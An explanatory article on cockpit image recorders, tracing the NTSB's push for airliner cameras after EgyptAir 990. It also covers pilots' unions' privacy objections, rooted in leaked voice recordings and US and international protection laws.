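# Cockpit image recorders and pilot resistance to recording crew behavior

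## What cockpit recordings capture and who decides on them

A cockpit image recorder, called an airborne image recorder in international rules, stores pictures of an aircraft's cockpit, instruments or crew for investigators to study after an accident. Airliners already carry a flight data recorder (FDR), which stores measurements of what the aircraft and its controls did, and a cockpit voice recorder (CVR), which stores speech and other sound in the cockpit. Since 2000 the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, has asked for cameras in airliner cockpits as well. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes and enforces the rules for US aircraft and airlines, has never required them, and pilots' unions oppose them.

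The dispute began because neither of the two existing recorders shows which pilot moved a control. Airline pilots sit side by side, and many of their levers and switches lie between them, within reach of both. When one of these moves, the FDR stores its new position, and the CVR may pick up a click, a question or a denial. Investigators have to work out who moved it from what the pilots said, and a pilot in an emergency may say very little. The NTSB faced this problem when it investigated the 1999 crash of EgyptAir 990, which it cited in its first request for cameras.

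### What each recorder stores

An FDR samples a set list of values at set intervals. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN body that sets international aviation standards, publishes its FDR requirements in *Annex 6 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2022). The newest types of aeroplane above 5,700 kg need an FDR that can record at least 82 parameters, and nearly all FDRs must keep the last 25 hours. *AS-2 Flight Recorders* (2018), published by Singapore's civil aviation authority, CAAS, gives sampling intervals such as four times a second for the aircraft's pitch and once a second for the position of each engine's fuel cut-off lever, where the aircraft's systems supply it. According to ICAO's *Manual on Flight Crew-Machine Interface Recordings* (2021), FDRs sample switch positions between once a second and once every four seconds. At the slowest rate,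 a pilot could flick a switch and return it between two samples, and the FDR would not record the change.

Some FDR measurements distinguish between the two pilots. On aeroplanes where each pilot's primary flight controls work independently, CAAS requires a separate record of each pilot's inputs. For a shared switch, the sensor registers only the switch's position, which is the same whichever pilot moved it.

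The CVR has at least four channels. Preferably, one records the captain's audio panel, one the co-pilot's, one any additional crew position, and one an area microphone that picks up the whole cockpit. Together they record radio calls, the interphone, announcements to passengers and background noise. ICAO requires CVRs to keep the last two hours, or the last 25 hours on aeroplanes above 27,000 kg that received their first individual airworthiness certificate in 2022 or later. The area microphone can also pick up the use of some switches, which make a distinctive sound when operated, according to ICAO's manual. The sound can establish that a switch moved and when, though the FDR may already show this.

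EUROCAE, a European body that writes technical specifications for aviation equipment, sets the tests for crash-protected recorders, which must withstand an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity and temperatures above 1,000 °C. The fixed containers are orange and carry an underwater beacon that works for at least 90 days. The different recorders need not be separate boxes. ICAO allows manufacturers to store images on either the CVR or the FDR, and new aeroplane types above 15,000 kg that need both recorders must carry two combined units, one near the cockpit and one as far aft as practicable. Lightweight recorders for smaller aircraft have their own EUROCAE specification.

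A camera would add a record of how the pilots handled the controls. It could show which seat an arm reached from, what a display read at the time, and whether anyone was touching a control when it moved. The images might be too infrequent for smooth video. The Flight Safety Foundation (2007) described a specification under which a general cockpit camera would keep four images a second for the most recent 30 minutes and one image a second for the rest of the previous two hours. At the higher rate, a one-second reach would appear in about four frames, which is probably enough to identify the hand, but a quick or accidental brush against a switch might fall between two frames.

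### Classes of image recorder

ICAO sorts image recorders by what the camera points at. Annex 6 leaves the definitions to an appendix, and the Singapore specification, which follows the same scheme, spells them out:

- Class A captures the general cockpit area, to supplement the other recorders.
- Class B captures displays of data-link messages, the text messages that crews and air traffic controllers exchange.
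- Class C captures instruments and control panels.

The specification that the Flight Safety Foundation described also includes type D for head-up displays and type E for views outside the cockpit, such as the cabin or cargo hold.

The dispute with pilots is mostly about Class A recorders, because their general view of the cockpit includes the crew. Under a CAAS privacy note, designers of these recorders may, as far as practical, keep the heads and shoulders of seated crew members out of the picture, but they are not required to. When an operator uses image sensors to record switches and displays, however, the images "shall not" capture heads and shoulders in the normal seated position. Singapore has no requirements for Class A recorders, so operators do not have to carry them.

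Images that leave out the pilots' heads would still show a hand on a switch, but investigators could not see where a pilot was looking and would miss some signs of illness or incapacitation. Leaving out heads does little to keep the crew anonymous, because after a crash the airline's records establish who was flying. It does protect the crew's dignity and their families, because broadcasters are less interested in footage without faces.

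### What the international rules require

ICAO publishes standards, which use "shall", and recommended practices, which use "should", and each member state then writes its own national rules. New text on recorders starts with ICAO's Flight Recorder Specific Working Group, which grew out of a panel founded in 1993. After some outlets reported in 2017 that ICAO was calling for video cameras in new aeroplanes, its spokesman, Anthony Philbin, told Avionics (2017) that this was incorrect and that ICAO was only asking states to comment on draft amendments.

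In 2018, the ICAO Council adopted provisions requiring some new aeroplanes to record what the electronic displays show the pilots and how the pilots operate switches and selectors. The provisions apply to aeroplane types above 27,000 kg whose makers apply for type certification from 1 January 2023. The recording, which ICAO calls a flight crew-machine interface recording, must cover at least the last two hours and be in a form that investigators can match to the cockpit audio. The provisions do not require a camera on the crew, and manufacturers can choose the recording method. ICAO's manual lists the FDR, screen capture for virtual switches, an image recorder and, for switches with a recognisable sound, the cockpit microphone. According to a summary of the manual published by GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards, ICAO did not require image recorders because of privacy concerns.

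This compromise leaves the original gap mostly open. A manufacturer can comply with sensors alone, and investigators would then know what the pilots saw and selected but not which pilot made the selection. The rule will also reach airline fleets slowly. ICAO goes by the application date of the original type certificate, so a new variant of an older airliner is exempt.

Since 2016, ICAO has accepted a Class C image recorder as an alternative to a flight data recorder on new turbine types of 5,700 kg or less, provided it captures the flight path and speed shown to the pilot. A camera pointed at the instrument panel can replace a data recorder where wiring up dozens of sensors would cost too much.

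The European Union's aviation regulator issued a technical standard for this equipment, *Aircraft Cockpit Image Recorder Systems* (2018), which relies on EUROCAE's crash-protection specification. The FAA has a counterpart, TSO-C176a. Such standards set the performance a manufacturer must reach to sell a recorder under them, but they do not require airlines to install one.

### How a US recommendation works

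The NTSB cannot make rules. When it wants a rule changed, it sends a formal safety recommendation to the responsible organisation, which for aircraft equipment is the FAA. According to The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, the NTSB asks for a formal reply, both sides' letters enter the public record, and the correspondence continues until the NTSB closes the recommendation. While a recommendation is open, the NTSB grades the FAA's replies as acceptable or unacceptable. It marks the recommendation "closed – acceptable action" if the FAA does what the board wanted, and "closed – unacceptable action" if the board gives up. It can also replace an old recommendation with a new one. Each recommendation's number gives the mode of transport, the year and the order of issue, so A-15-7 and A-15-8, both on cockpit image recorders, are the seventh and eighth aviation recommendations of 2015.

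The FAA faces no penalty for an unacceptable grade from the board. The board can add public pressure by placing an item on its list of most wanted safety improvements, but the FAA can still refuse, and the exchange can go on for decades. The agencies also have different concerns, since investigators look at what evidence was missing and regulators have to justify the cost of a rule across a whole fleet.

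The FAA often takes such questions to a committee that includes the industry. In 2023 it set up one on recorders and related technology, which reported its progress in the *Investigative Technologies Aviation Rulemaking Committee Interim Report* (2025). The committee must estimate the costs and benefits of any rule change it proposes. Its three co-chairs come from the FAA, the trade group Airlines for America and the Air Line Pilots Association, International (ALPA), the largest pilots' union, with members in the United States and Canada. The union therefore helps to draft the advice on which the FAA will act, as well as lobbying from outside. Congress can bypass this process by ordering the FAA to write a rule.

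How much evidence a camera would add depends on which aircraft a rule covers. US operating rules place scheduled airlines under Part 121 and charter and commuter operators under Part 135. A Part 121 airliner already has an FDR and a CVR, and a camera would supplement them. The case for cameras is hardest to make there, and airline pilots also have the strongest unions. Part 135 operators also fly light helicopters and other small aircraft, many of which have no FDR, so a camera might supply most of the evidence. But these operators are the least able to afford the equipment. The FAA committee estimated that hardware would cost from $3,000 for a light data recording unit to $60,000 for an FDR.

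### Purpose limitation and the pilots' unions

Pilots' unions accept recording on the condition that recordings made for safety investigation are not used for discipline, prosecution, litigation or publicity. This rule is called purpose limitation.

ICAO's Annex 6 contains a version of this rule, and the strength of the protection depends on what the recorder captures. Class A images, which show people, receive the same treatment as cockpit voice recordings. States may not allow anyone to use them outside an accident or incident investigation, with three exceptions. An airline's safety management system may use relevant parts of a transcript with the names removed. Courts may seek a recording for criminal proceedings unrelated to an accident or incident investigation. Technicians may replay a recording to check that the equipment works. Class B and Class C images, which show only instruments,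 fall under the looser rule for FDR data, which also lets operators use recordings for maintenance and routine analysis of flight data.

Equipment can help limit how recordings are used. CAAS requires a flight-deck erase function on aircraft that receive their first individual airworthiness certificate from 2023. After a flight, the crew can use it to alter the voice and image recordings so that ordinary playback or copying no longer works. The function must not operate in flight, and accident investigators can still recover the material with specialised techniques.

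Purpose limitation is based on the idea of a non-punitive safety culture, often called a just culture. People who expect punishment for honest mistakes tend to hide them, so an airline or regulator doesn't learn of them until one causes an accident. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's guidance on image recordings, *AMC1 CAT.GEN.MPA.195(f)(3) Handling of flight recorder recordings*, provides for crew representatives to help assess the images and for any retraining to be constructive and non-punitive. It also allows stronger action in cases of gross negligence or significant continuing safety concern, so someone has to decide which cases qualify.

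Robinson Helicopter fits cockpit recorders as standard and gets access to their data through its sales agreements. Its chief executive, David Smith, acknowledged to The Air Current that the company must keep the data anonymous and secure and prevent its punitive use. Supporters can cite such limits to argue that cameras are acceptable because the rules confine them to safety. Opponents answer that the same assurance was given for the cockpit voice recorder (CVR) and was not kept.

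The International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) makes that second argument in *Airborne Image Recorders* (2021). It says it accepted voice recorders after national authorities assured it that they would protect the contents, and it lists recordings that reached the media anyway. It will oppose image recorders until someone effectively prevents such misuse. IFALPA's *Protection of All Cockpit Recordings* (2023) points to a weakness in Annex 13, ICAO's rules for accident investigation. The annex protects "cockpit voice recordings" and "airborne image recordings", but ICAO has never defined either term, so each state decides which recordings qualify.

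ALPA shares the worry about misuse and also objects to video as evidence. In a July 2025 statement to The Air Current, the union argued that investigators can misread video images and reach the wrong conclusions, and that the money would do more good if spent on better data from existing systems and on equipment that helps pilots avoid accidents. An effective legal guarantee would meet IFALPA's condition, but ALPA would still need to be persuaded that images would give investigators information that better data could not.

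## 1964 to 2000: voice recorders, leaked recordings and the law that followed

The unions trace their complaint about broken assurances to the 1960s, when the US government first required airliners to carry voice recorders. The Federal Aviation Agency, as the FAA was then called, published the proposed rule in December 1963. ALPA objected that recordings would invade pilots' privacy and that airlines and the agency might use them to punish crews. According to ALPA's *Committee Corner*, the union asked that any such rule also ban using the recordings for anything except accident investigation.

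### What the 1964 rule promised

The final rule, in the Federal Aviation Agency's *Civil Air Regulations Amendments* (1964), took effect on 2 September 1964 without that prohibition. Christopher Julius, an NTSB attorney, said at the NTSB's *Public Hearing Concerning Aviation Image Recording* (2004) that the agency's stated reasons were that it could not bind the courts and could not specify by rule who might read out the tapes even if it wanted to. The agency did announce that it would not use recordings in its own enforcement cases.

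The equipment gave pilots some protection that the rule did not. A July 1964 press report, *Cockpit Voice Recorder To Aid Flight Safety*, described a new model from the Lockheed Aircraft Service Company that held 30 minutes of sound on a closed loop of magnetic tape. New sound replaced the oldest, so after an ordinary flight only the last half hour remained. Crews could also erase the tape after landing if their airline had fitted a bulk-erase function, which the agency neither required nor prohibited. IFALPA still wants this function on every commercial flight deck.

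The Air Current judged that the NTSB exaggerated when its 2000 letter asking for cameras recalled the "bold support" airline pilots had given to voice recorders. ALPA's conduct at the time supports that judgment. The union accepted the recorders, and its president, Henry Duffy, told Congress in 1990 that the need to find the cause of an accident had outweighed the crew's privacy. But ALPA kept asking for the restriction it had failed to win. When the FAA proposed a new flight recorder rule in January 1969, the union gave it "qualified support", said it was increasingly concerned about misuse of recorded information, and asked for an express ban on using that information for discipline.

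Pilots also remember a firmer promise than the one in the rule. *Pilots fight cockpit cameras*, in The Daily Herald, reported ALPA's account that pilots had been told the tapes would be used only for accident investigation and kept from the public. Jim Johnson, who managed ALPA's legal department, said more cautiously at the NTSB hearing that pilots had believed this in 1964 and that the belief was probably reasonable. Officials or airlines may have given informal assurances, but the government's written commitment covered only FAA enforcement, and ALPA knew this because it had asked for more.

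### Delta 1141

On 31 August 1988, Delta Air Lines flight 1141, a Boeing 727 with 108 people aboard, crashed on take-off from Dallas/Fort Worth. Fourteen people died, but the captain, first officer and flight engineer survived. They had not extended the flaps and slats, the wing surfaces that provide extra lift at low speed, and the alarm that should have warned them did not sound. The voice recording helped to establish this, because investigators heard the pilots announce the flap setting but did not hear the flap lever move.

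They also heard a long conversation unrelated to the flight, which FAA rules prohibit before take-off. The crew and a flight attendant discussed the coming presidential election and earlier crashes. The Deseret News article *Flight 1141 crew joked about dating habits* quotes one crew member as saying they should talk about the flight attendants' dating habits, so that the media would have "a juicy tidbit" if they crashed. He was referring to leaked remarks from the cockpit recording of a Continental Airlines crash in Denver the previous November. The official transcript left out those remarks, which were about a flight attendant, but The Denver Post had obtained and published them at about the time of the Dallas accident.

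The public learned what was on the Delta tape partly through leaks. Within days of the crash, a source who had heard the tape described the dating joke to The Washington Post, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Crash Investigators Talk With Flight 1141’s Injured Co-Pilot*. About a week after the crash, the Dallas Times Herald reported from a partial transcript, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Not Gonna Make It,’ Tape Shows Delta Pilot Said*. That transcript was probably leaked too.

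The NTSB released other information officially. The day after the accident, one of its officials told reporters about the stall warning and the crew's talk of an engine problem, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pilot Tape Reveals Alarm Went Off During Takeoff*. Two months later, the board released documents showing that the pilots had chatted with a flight attendant for 13 minutes before take-off, the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported. The board left 10 of the recording's 30 minutes out of its transcripts because it did not consider them pertinent. It could not reasonably have left out all the chatter, because it later named poor cockpit discipline as one of the accident's two probable causes.

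In 1982 Congress had written into law the NTSB's practice of publishing transcripts of the pertinent parts and withholding the audio, which the board might otherwise have had to release under the Freedom of Information Act. But the law did not apply to airlines, and the board had returned the tape to Delta. A Texas state court ordered Delta to give it to a local television station. Delta released the tape on 1 August 1989, and local and national television broadcast the recording, which ended with a scream and the sound of the aircraft breaking apart.

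The broadcast embarrassed the crew before a national audience, but Delta had already fired all three a month earlier. The recording may still have counted against them through lawful use of its transcript. The Los Angeles Times' *Post-Crash Survey Faults Delta for Continued Cockpit ‘Lapses’* quoted Harry Alger, a Delta vice-president who had reviewed a transcript before he testified to the NTSB. He disputed that the crew seemed complacent but called some of their actions "disappointing". The flight engineer, whom the NTSB did not fault, could not find other work as a commercial pilot, but Delta later reinstated him.

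ALPA threatened to order its members to switch off their voice recorders. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989) reported that the union withdrew the threat within days, after the government assured it that officials would seek a law against releasing the tapes. The next day's edition of *The Nation* (1989) reported that the NTSB had voted 5 to 0 to express regret at the Texas order. Board members called the broadcast "lurid entertainment" and a threat to their work.

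Different kinds of disclosure need different remedies, although unions citing cases like this, as ALPA did in 2004, tend to treat them all as the same broken promise. Stricter control over who hears a tape might have stopped The Washington Post's source, but not the Texas court, which was dealing with a tape that Delta held. A law against releasing audio would have stopped the broadcast, but Delta's managers could still have read the NTSB's transcript.

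The NTSB restricts access to recordings to prevent leaks. By 2004, only four of its officials could hear a recording without special permission, and everyone who listened had to sign a log each time. Airline and union representatives who helped with a transcript signed a nondisclosure agreement and could not bring electronic devices into the laboratory. Staff destroyed the representatives' notes before they left. Julius said the board had never authorised the release of a recording.

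### The laws of 1990 and 2000

Limiting the disclosure of recordings in court required legislation, which Congress passed in 1990. ALPA's draft would have kept recordings at the NTSB and out of all litigation, but Johnson said this was "too big of a bite" for Congress. The union settled for restrictions on what courts could order, and in 2000 Congress extended the protections to video. The rules are in two sections of title 49 of the US Code.

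Section 1114(c) bars the NTSB from publicly disclosing "any part of a cockpit voice or video recorder recording" from an accident or incident that it investigates. But the board must publish the parts of a transcript that it considers relevant, along with any relevant written description of what a video shows. It does this at its public hearing on the accident or, if it holds none, when it places most of the other factual reports in the public docket. It may also refer to a recording in a safety recommendation at any time.

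The NTSB asked for the video provision because it expected pilots to resist cameras that had less legal protection than voice recorders. ALPA did not seek stricter rules for video at that point. Johnson had advised the union to accept equal treatment as a first step.

Equal treatment is harder to apply to pictures than to speech. A transcript mostly repeats what the pilots said, but someone describing a video must decide what a movement was. Steve Wallace of the FAA asked Julius how the NTSB would describe something so subjective, and Julius replied only that its technical staff could do it. Readings from filmed instruments are simpler, and Julius agreed that the board could release a table of them as a written description. The board would not broadcast the images, but it could still publish its interpretation of the pilots' gestures.

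Section 1154 governs the courts. Its main concern is discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which each side can demand evidence from the other. Before 1990, litigants obtained voice recordings from airlines almost automatically. Now a judge has to go through several steps:

1. The judge reviews the material in private and decides whether the published transcript gives the party enough information for a fair trial.
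2. If it does not, the judge considers whether a fuller transcript would be enough.
3. If a fuller transcript would also fall short, the judge may order disclosure of all or part of the recording.
4. The judge must then issue a protective order that keeps the material within the case.
5. If a party uses unpublished material at trial, the court must place it under seal.

Johnson had meant the conditions for disclosure to be so strict that judges would not find them met. "I was wrong," he told the hearing. In every major accident case he knew of, the court had ordered disclosure of all or nearly all of the recording. He guessed that this had happened six or seven times in the previous five years.

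The litigation over USAir 427, a Boeing 737 that crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994, shows why judges grant these requests. The families' lawyers asked for the tape, and USAir and ALPA opposed them. Michael Demetrio, a lead lawyer for the families, pointed out that USAir and Boeing had both relied on analysis of the tape in their submissions to the NTSB. The families could not answer that analysis without hearing the tape themselves. Demetrio had also learned from a USAir pilot in the NTSB's transcription group that the group had settled on the wording without fully agreeing on it.

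ALPA's lawyers have suggested in such cases that technicians separate the mechanical noises from the voices, so that litigants hear only the noises. Plaintiffs' lawyers reply that they also need to hear stress and inflection, and judges have mostly sided with them. In the USAir litigation, a federal judge released parts of the tape and a state judge released all of it, both after issuing protective orders. Mark Dombroff, who represented USAir, believed that nobody had broken the orders. Demetrio said he kept such tapes in a safe.

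The 1990 law therefore did one of the two things ALPA wanted. Johnson knew of no voice recording from a US accident that had reached the public since it passed, but litigants still obtained the tapes. Dombroff said the recording helped the defence in almost every case he had handled, because it showed the crew's skill and professionalism, and that airlines tended to settle quickly when it didn't help. He had an interest in presenting his clients well, but if he is right, ALPA objects to the use of recordings in court more because of the purpose they were made for than because pilots lose cases.

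### American 965 and the limits of US law

In December 1995, an American Airlines Boeing 757 hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia. In 2000, Dateline NBC, a US television news programme, broadcast audio from the plane's voice recorder. The NTSB opposed this, but Julius told the hearing that he knew of no US law the broadcast had broken.

Neither statute applied. Section 1114(c) restricts what the NTSB may disclose from its own investigations, and Colombia led this one because the crash happened there. John David of the Allied Pilots Association, the union for American's pilots, said the NTSB had given the tape to the Colombian authorities. Section 1154 restricts what parties to a US lawsuit may obtain, so it does not cover a broadcaster that gets a recording some other way. The gap remained for later crashes abroad, including Germanwings 9525 in France in 2015, when details of the voice recording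 leaked to the press.

ICAO's Annex 13 called for protection of such recordings, and Robert MacIntosh of the NTSB called the broadcast a betrayal of the international convention. But ICAO cannot punish a country that fails to keep a recording confidential. Carol Carmody, who chaired the hearing and had represented the United States at ICAO, said it had only moral suasion.

The officials and the unions also disagreed about how much one broadcast should matter. MacIntosh estimated that accidents had destroyed about 250 aircraft worldwide in the previous ten years, and he asked Johnson how many other recordings had become public. Johnson said some had, in countries without protection, but he could not give a number. Julius called Cali an anomaly, and David replied that "one anomaly is enough". Without a count, nobody could say how likely a disclosure was, but pilots on international routes had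 reason to worry because US law offered no protection if their aircraft crashed abroad.

### Criminal cases and Ansett New Zealand 703

The US statutes do not prohibit using recordings to prosecute pilots. Julius said he had never known it to happen in the United States, so American pilots were relying on custom for protection. In the late 1990s, New Zealand pilots learned that a court might give police access to recordings.

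On 9 June 1995, Ansett New Zealand flight 703, a Dash 8 turboprop, was approaching Palmerston North when its right main landing gear failed to extend. While the first officer worked through the procedure for lowering it, the captain let the aircraft descend into high ground. Four people died, and both pilots survived. During a criminal inquiry, the police asked the Transport Accident Investigation Commission for the voice recording, but the commission refused to hand it over.

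The High Court supported the commission and held that the recording was inadmissible. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision, ruling that the police were entitled to the tape and that prosecutors could use it in court. New Zealand had agreed to Annex 13 but had not yet written the relevant protection into its own law. Parliament added it in an act that came into force on 10 September 1999 but covered only later accidents. Prosecutors charged the captain, Garry Sotheran, with four counts of manslaughter and three of injuring passengers. A jury acquitted him on all counts in 2001.

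The investigators protected the recording and nobody leaked it, but the police obtained the right to it through the courts. The case supports the unions' view that an international standard is of little use until a country enacts it. It also shows that a legislature can supply the missing protection. Johnson called the New Zealand act the unions' most significant success abroad.

### Discipline by employers

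US law also leaves airlines largely free to use recordings against their own pilots. Section 1114(c) binds the NTSB, section 1154 binds the parties to a lawsuit, and the 1964 undertaking binds the FAA. None of them stops an airline from playing a tape that the NTSB has returned. When Wallace said that companies had used voice recordings for discipline, Julius replied that he had heard of a few instances but did not know the facts. Two decades later, in FLYING's *FAA Proposes Extending Cockpit Voice Recording to 25 Hours*, ALPA's president complained that although the law required the NTSB to protect recordings, it did not prevent airlines or others from disclosing them.

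Pilots' main defence is their union contract. Some of ALPA's collective agreements limit what an airline may do with a recording, but each union has to negotiate such a clause, and pilots without a union contract are not covered. Johnson suggested that the NTSB keep the recordings permanently and, if an airline claimed the tape as its property, give the airline a blank tape. That would keep the audio from managers and remove the copy that litigants usually seek. He did not know whether ALPA had ever formally proposed it.

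## 2000: EgyptAir 990 and the first recommendation for cameras

The NTSB first asked for cameras in airliners on 11 April 2000, while pilots were still angry about Dateline's broadcast of the Cali recording. In February it had called for video recorders on smaller turbine aircraft as a substitute for the FDR and CVR they lacked. Airliners already carried both, so the board had to explain what they had missed. Its main example was EgyptAir 990, a crash it was still investigating.

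### The flight and its recordings

EgyptAir flight 990, a Boeing 767, left New York for Cairo early on 31 October 1999. About half an hour later it crashed into the Atlantic some 60 miles south of Nantucket, Massachusetts, killing all 217 people aboard. Because the crash happened in international waters, Egypt was responsible for the investigation, but it asked the United States to take over.

The flight carried relief pilots as well as the crew who began it. According to The Air Current, the relief first officer persuaded the first officer on duty to hand over his seat about 20 minutes after take-off. Soon afterward, the captain left for the lavatory, and the CVR recorded the relief first officer saying in Arabic, "I rely on God."

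The FDR sampled more than 150 parameters, and NTSB chairman Jim Hall summarised the readings in *Safety Recommendation* (2000), the letter that asked the FAA for cameras. The aircraft was flying normally at about 33,000 feet until the autopilot disconnected. About eight seconds later, the elevators, the tail surfaces that pitch the nose up or down, moved sharply nose-down, and both engines lost power. The aircraft dived at up to 40 degrees. The relief first officer repeated his phrase seven more times before the captain asked, "What's happening?"

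In the last 15 seconds of data, the left elevator, on the captain's side, was nose-up and the right one was nose-down. The engines' fuel control levers moved from "run" to "cut-off", and the handle for the speed brakes, panels that add drag, moved to its deployed position. The captain asked whether the relief first officer had shut the engines, and he replied, "It's shut." The captain told the relief first officer several times to pull with him before the voice recording ended.

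The recordings ended before the flight did, probably because the recorders lost power when the engines stopped. Radar data in the Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 767-366ER SU-GAP, Sunday 31 October 1999* indicate that the aircraft pulled out of the dive, climbed to about 25,000 feet, turned, and descended again until it hit the sea.

### Why Egypt rejected the NTSB's finding

The NTSB adopted its final report on 13 March 2002. It found no evidence of mechanical failure, and its tests showed that the captain and first officer could split the elevators by working their controls against each other. It gave the probable cause as the aircraft's departure from normal flight and its crash "as a result of the relief first officer's flight control inputs". It did not determine why he made them.

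The aviation journalist David Learmount reported that Egypt's investigators, in a 200-page analysis, blamed the dive on a double failure among the power control actuators, which move the elevators. The Egyptian Civil Aviation Authority accused the NTSB of using "selected facts and speculative conclusions to support a predetermined theory". It objected that the board had found no motive and had ignored evidence that nobody about to do something evil would use the phrase the relief first officer repeated. Learmount judged that the two sides agreed only on the path the aircraft flew.

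An actuator failure could explain the dive, but it would not move the fuel levers. Somebody almost certainly moved them by hand, though pilots may shut an engine down to restart it. The phrase could have come from a man who had decided to crash or from a frightened man whose aircraft had stopped responding to the controls.

### What pictures could have settled

Hall told Congress that video would have shown who was in the cockpit, who sat where and what happened once the aircraft left controlled flight. Some of the open questions suit a camera better than others:

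| Open question | Evidence from the two recorders | What a camera could have added |
|---|---|---|
| Who was in the cockpit, and in which seat? | Voices | A direct answer |
| Did anyone push the nose down? | Elevator positions | Whose hands were on the control column and which way it moved |
| Who shut off the fuel? | Lever positions, the captain's question and an unclear reply | Whose hand moved the levers |
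| Were the pilots working against each other? | Elevators pointing in opposite directions | Their grip and posture, but not the force they used |
| What happened after the recorders stopped? | Nothing | Pictures, if the camera had its own power supply |
| Why did the relief first officer act as he did? | The repeated phrase | Signs of illness or alarm, but not a motive |

Images would have helped most with the second question, because the two governments' theories imply different actions by the relief first officer. Egypt could hardly have kept blaming the actuators for the dive if the images showed him pushing the column forward as it began, and the NTSB would have had to abandon its own finding if they showed him pulling back while the nose dropped. The camera would also have needed to work in the dark, since the dive began at about 1:50 a.m.

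Pictures would have been much less help with the relief first officer's reasons. Hall wrote that investigators might never resolve "the circumstances prompting the actions" because they had no images. Images could have shown some circumstances, such as a warning on a display, but they could not have answered Egypt's objection about the missing motive. After he left the board, Hall told CBS News that cameras would have helped to determine whether the co-pilot had crashed the aircraft deliberately. He was probably right, since footage could have shown whether the co-pilot pushed the nose down, cut the fuel and resisted the captain, which a pilot is unlikely to do by accident. After Air India 171 crashed in 2025, investigators again faced the question of who had moved the fuel switches.

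### The other four accidents

The letter cited four earlier investigations, starting with an incident involving USAir 105, a Boeing 737, at Kansas City on 8 September 1989. The NTSB first wrote that investigators needed cockpit video in its report on that incident. It foresaw that electronic displays and data-link messages would let pilots make selections that neither recorder would register. It made no recommendation then because it did not consider the technology ready.

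Two of the other aircraft filled with smoke. ValuJet 592, a DC-9, crashed after leaving Miami on 11 May 1996, and Swissair 111, an MD-11 bound for Geneva, crashed off Nova Scotia on 2 September 1998. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1999), a letter about better power supplies for recorders, ValuJet's recorders stopped 40 to 50 seconds before impact and Swissair's nearly six minutes before. Investigators did not know how thick the smoke was in either cockpit or whether the crews' efforts to clear it had worked. They also did not know whether smoke had overcome the Swissair pilots before the crash.

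SilkAir 185, a Boeing 737, dived from 35,000 feet into a river in Indonesia on 19 December 1997, killing 104 people. The cockpit voice recorder had stopped almost six minutes before the flight data recorder, which stopped nearly two minutes before impact. Investigators could find no fault that would stop the two recorders at different times. Somebody in the cockpit may have pulled their circuit breakers, and a camera might have shown who did it.

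ALPA's president, Duane Woerth, disputed the value of cameras in these cases when he testified to Congress on the day of the recommendation (House Subcommittee on Aviation, *Issues Arising Out of the Egypt Air Crash*, 2000). He said an image recorder would probably have failed on the Swissair and ValuJet flights because fire had burned through the cables that supplied the other recorders. On the SilkAir flight, he said, whoever disabled the other recorders would probably have disabled the camera too.

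Woerth had a good point about the last minutes of the two fires. But the NTSB was at least as interested in the first minutes, when the recorders were still working and the crews were deciding what to do about the smoke. To address the SilkAir case, the board proposed putting the circuit breakers for all recorders out of the crew's reach. That would have answered Woerth's objection, but it also weakened the case for a camera, because a CVR the crew couldn't switch off might have been enough to explain the dive.

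### Recommendations A-00-30 and A-00-31

The NTSB made one recommendation for existing aircraft and another for new ones. Both covered aircraft that already had to carry a CVR and an FDR and that operated under Part 121, Part 135 or Part 125 (which governs large aeroplanes that do not sell flights to the public).

- A-00-30 asked the FAA to require a crash-protected image recorder on existing aircraft by 1 January 2005, mounted towards the rear, where it was most likely to survive.
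- A-00-31 asked it to require two such recorders on aircraft built after 1 January 2003, one as close to the cockpit as practicable and the other as far aft as practicable.

Each recorder was to keep at least the last two hours of colour images showing the entire cockpit, including every control position and every action by the people inside. If the aircraft's power failed, an independent supply was to start automatically and run the recorder and its cameras for 10 minutes. On EgyptAir 990, this backup power might have allowed the cameras to record the climb and the second descent.

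The retrofit (A-00-30) was the weaker design because its single recorder, at the back of the aircraft, depended on a long run of cable from the cockpit. The board had acknowledged in 1999 that damaged wiring might have made backup power useless on ValuJet 592. Woerth's objection about burnt cables therefore applied mainly to the retrofit, since A-00-31 largely addressed the problem by adding a second recorder close to the cockpit.

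The board left the frame rate and other technical details to EUROCAE, which had not finished its standard for image recorders. The board also had no cost estimate for Congress. Vernon Ellingstad, its research director, said only that a typical FDR cost about $20,000 and used similar memory.

Neither recommendation would have put a camera on EgyptAir 990. Representative Peter DeFazio raised this problem at the hearing, saying that the proposals before Congress would not apply to the pilot of a foreign airline. Three of the five flights in the NTSB's letter belonged to foreign airlines. *Cameras to be fitted in US plane cockpits*, in The Independent, predicted that other countries would probably follow an American rule, but the FAA could not require them to.

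### The NTSB's answer on privacy

Hall acknowledged the privacy problem in his letter. But given the history of complex investigations that lacked crucial information about the cockpit, he wrote, "the safety of the flying public must take precedence." The board was counting on legislation to protect confidentiality, and Congress passed it later that year.

The letter also said that cameras did not have to point at the pilots' faces, but it required image recorders to capture the identities of the people in the cockpit. Representative Pat Danner asked how investigators would tell two pilots apart. Bernard Loeb, the board's director of aviation safety, said they would use build and other physical characteristics, along with the voices on the CVR, which colleagues could identify.

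The subcommittee's chairman, John Duncan, asked whether encryption could keep the pictures off the evening news. Ellingstad said the technology existed to restrict playback to a single readout station. But foreign authorities would need access after accidents abroad, and airlines would need to check that their cameras worked. The board did not include encryption in its recommendations.

### First reactions

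Woerth told the hearing that cockpit video was "an egregious invasion of privacy for minimal, if any, safety data". He pointed to the Cali broadcast and asked members to imagine a dead pilot's family seeing his last moments on television.

Others asked why pilots should be exempt from being filmed at work when many workers already accepted it. In *Cockpit Cameras*, a letter to the Los Angeles Times, Richard Harmer wondered what private things pilots were doing while they were responsible for passengers' lives. Duncan asked Woerth a similar question, citing bank tellers and shop assistants who work on camera all day. Woerth did not answer directly, but said that the money should go to preventing accidents and that four national safety initiatives since 1994 had set priorities without mentioning cockpit video.

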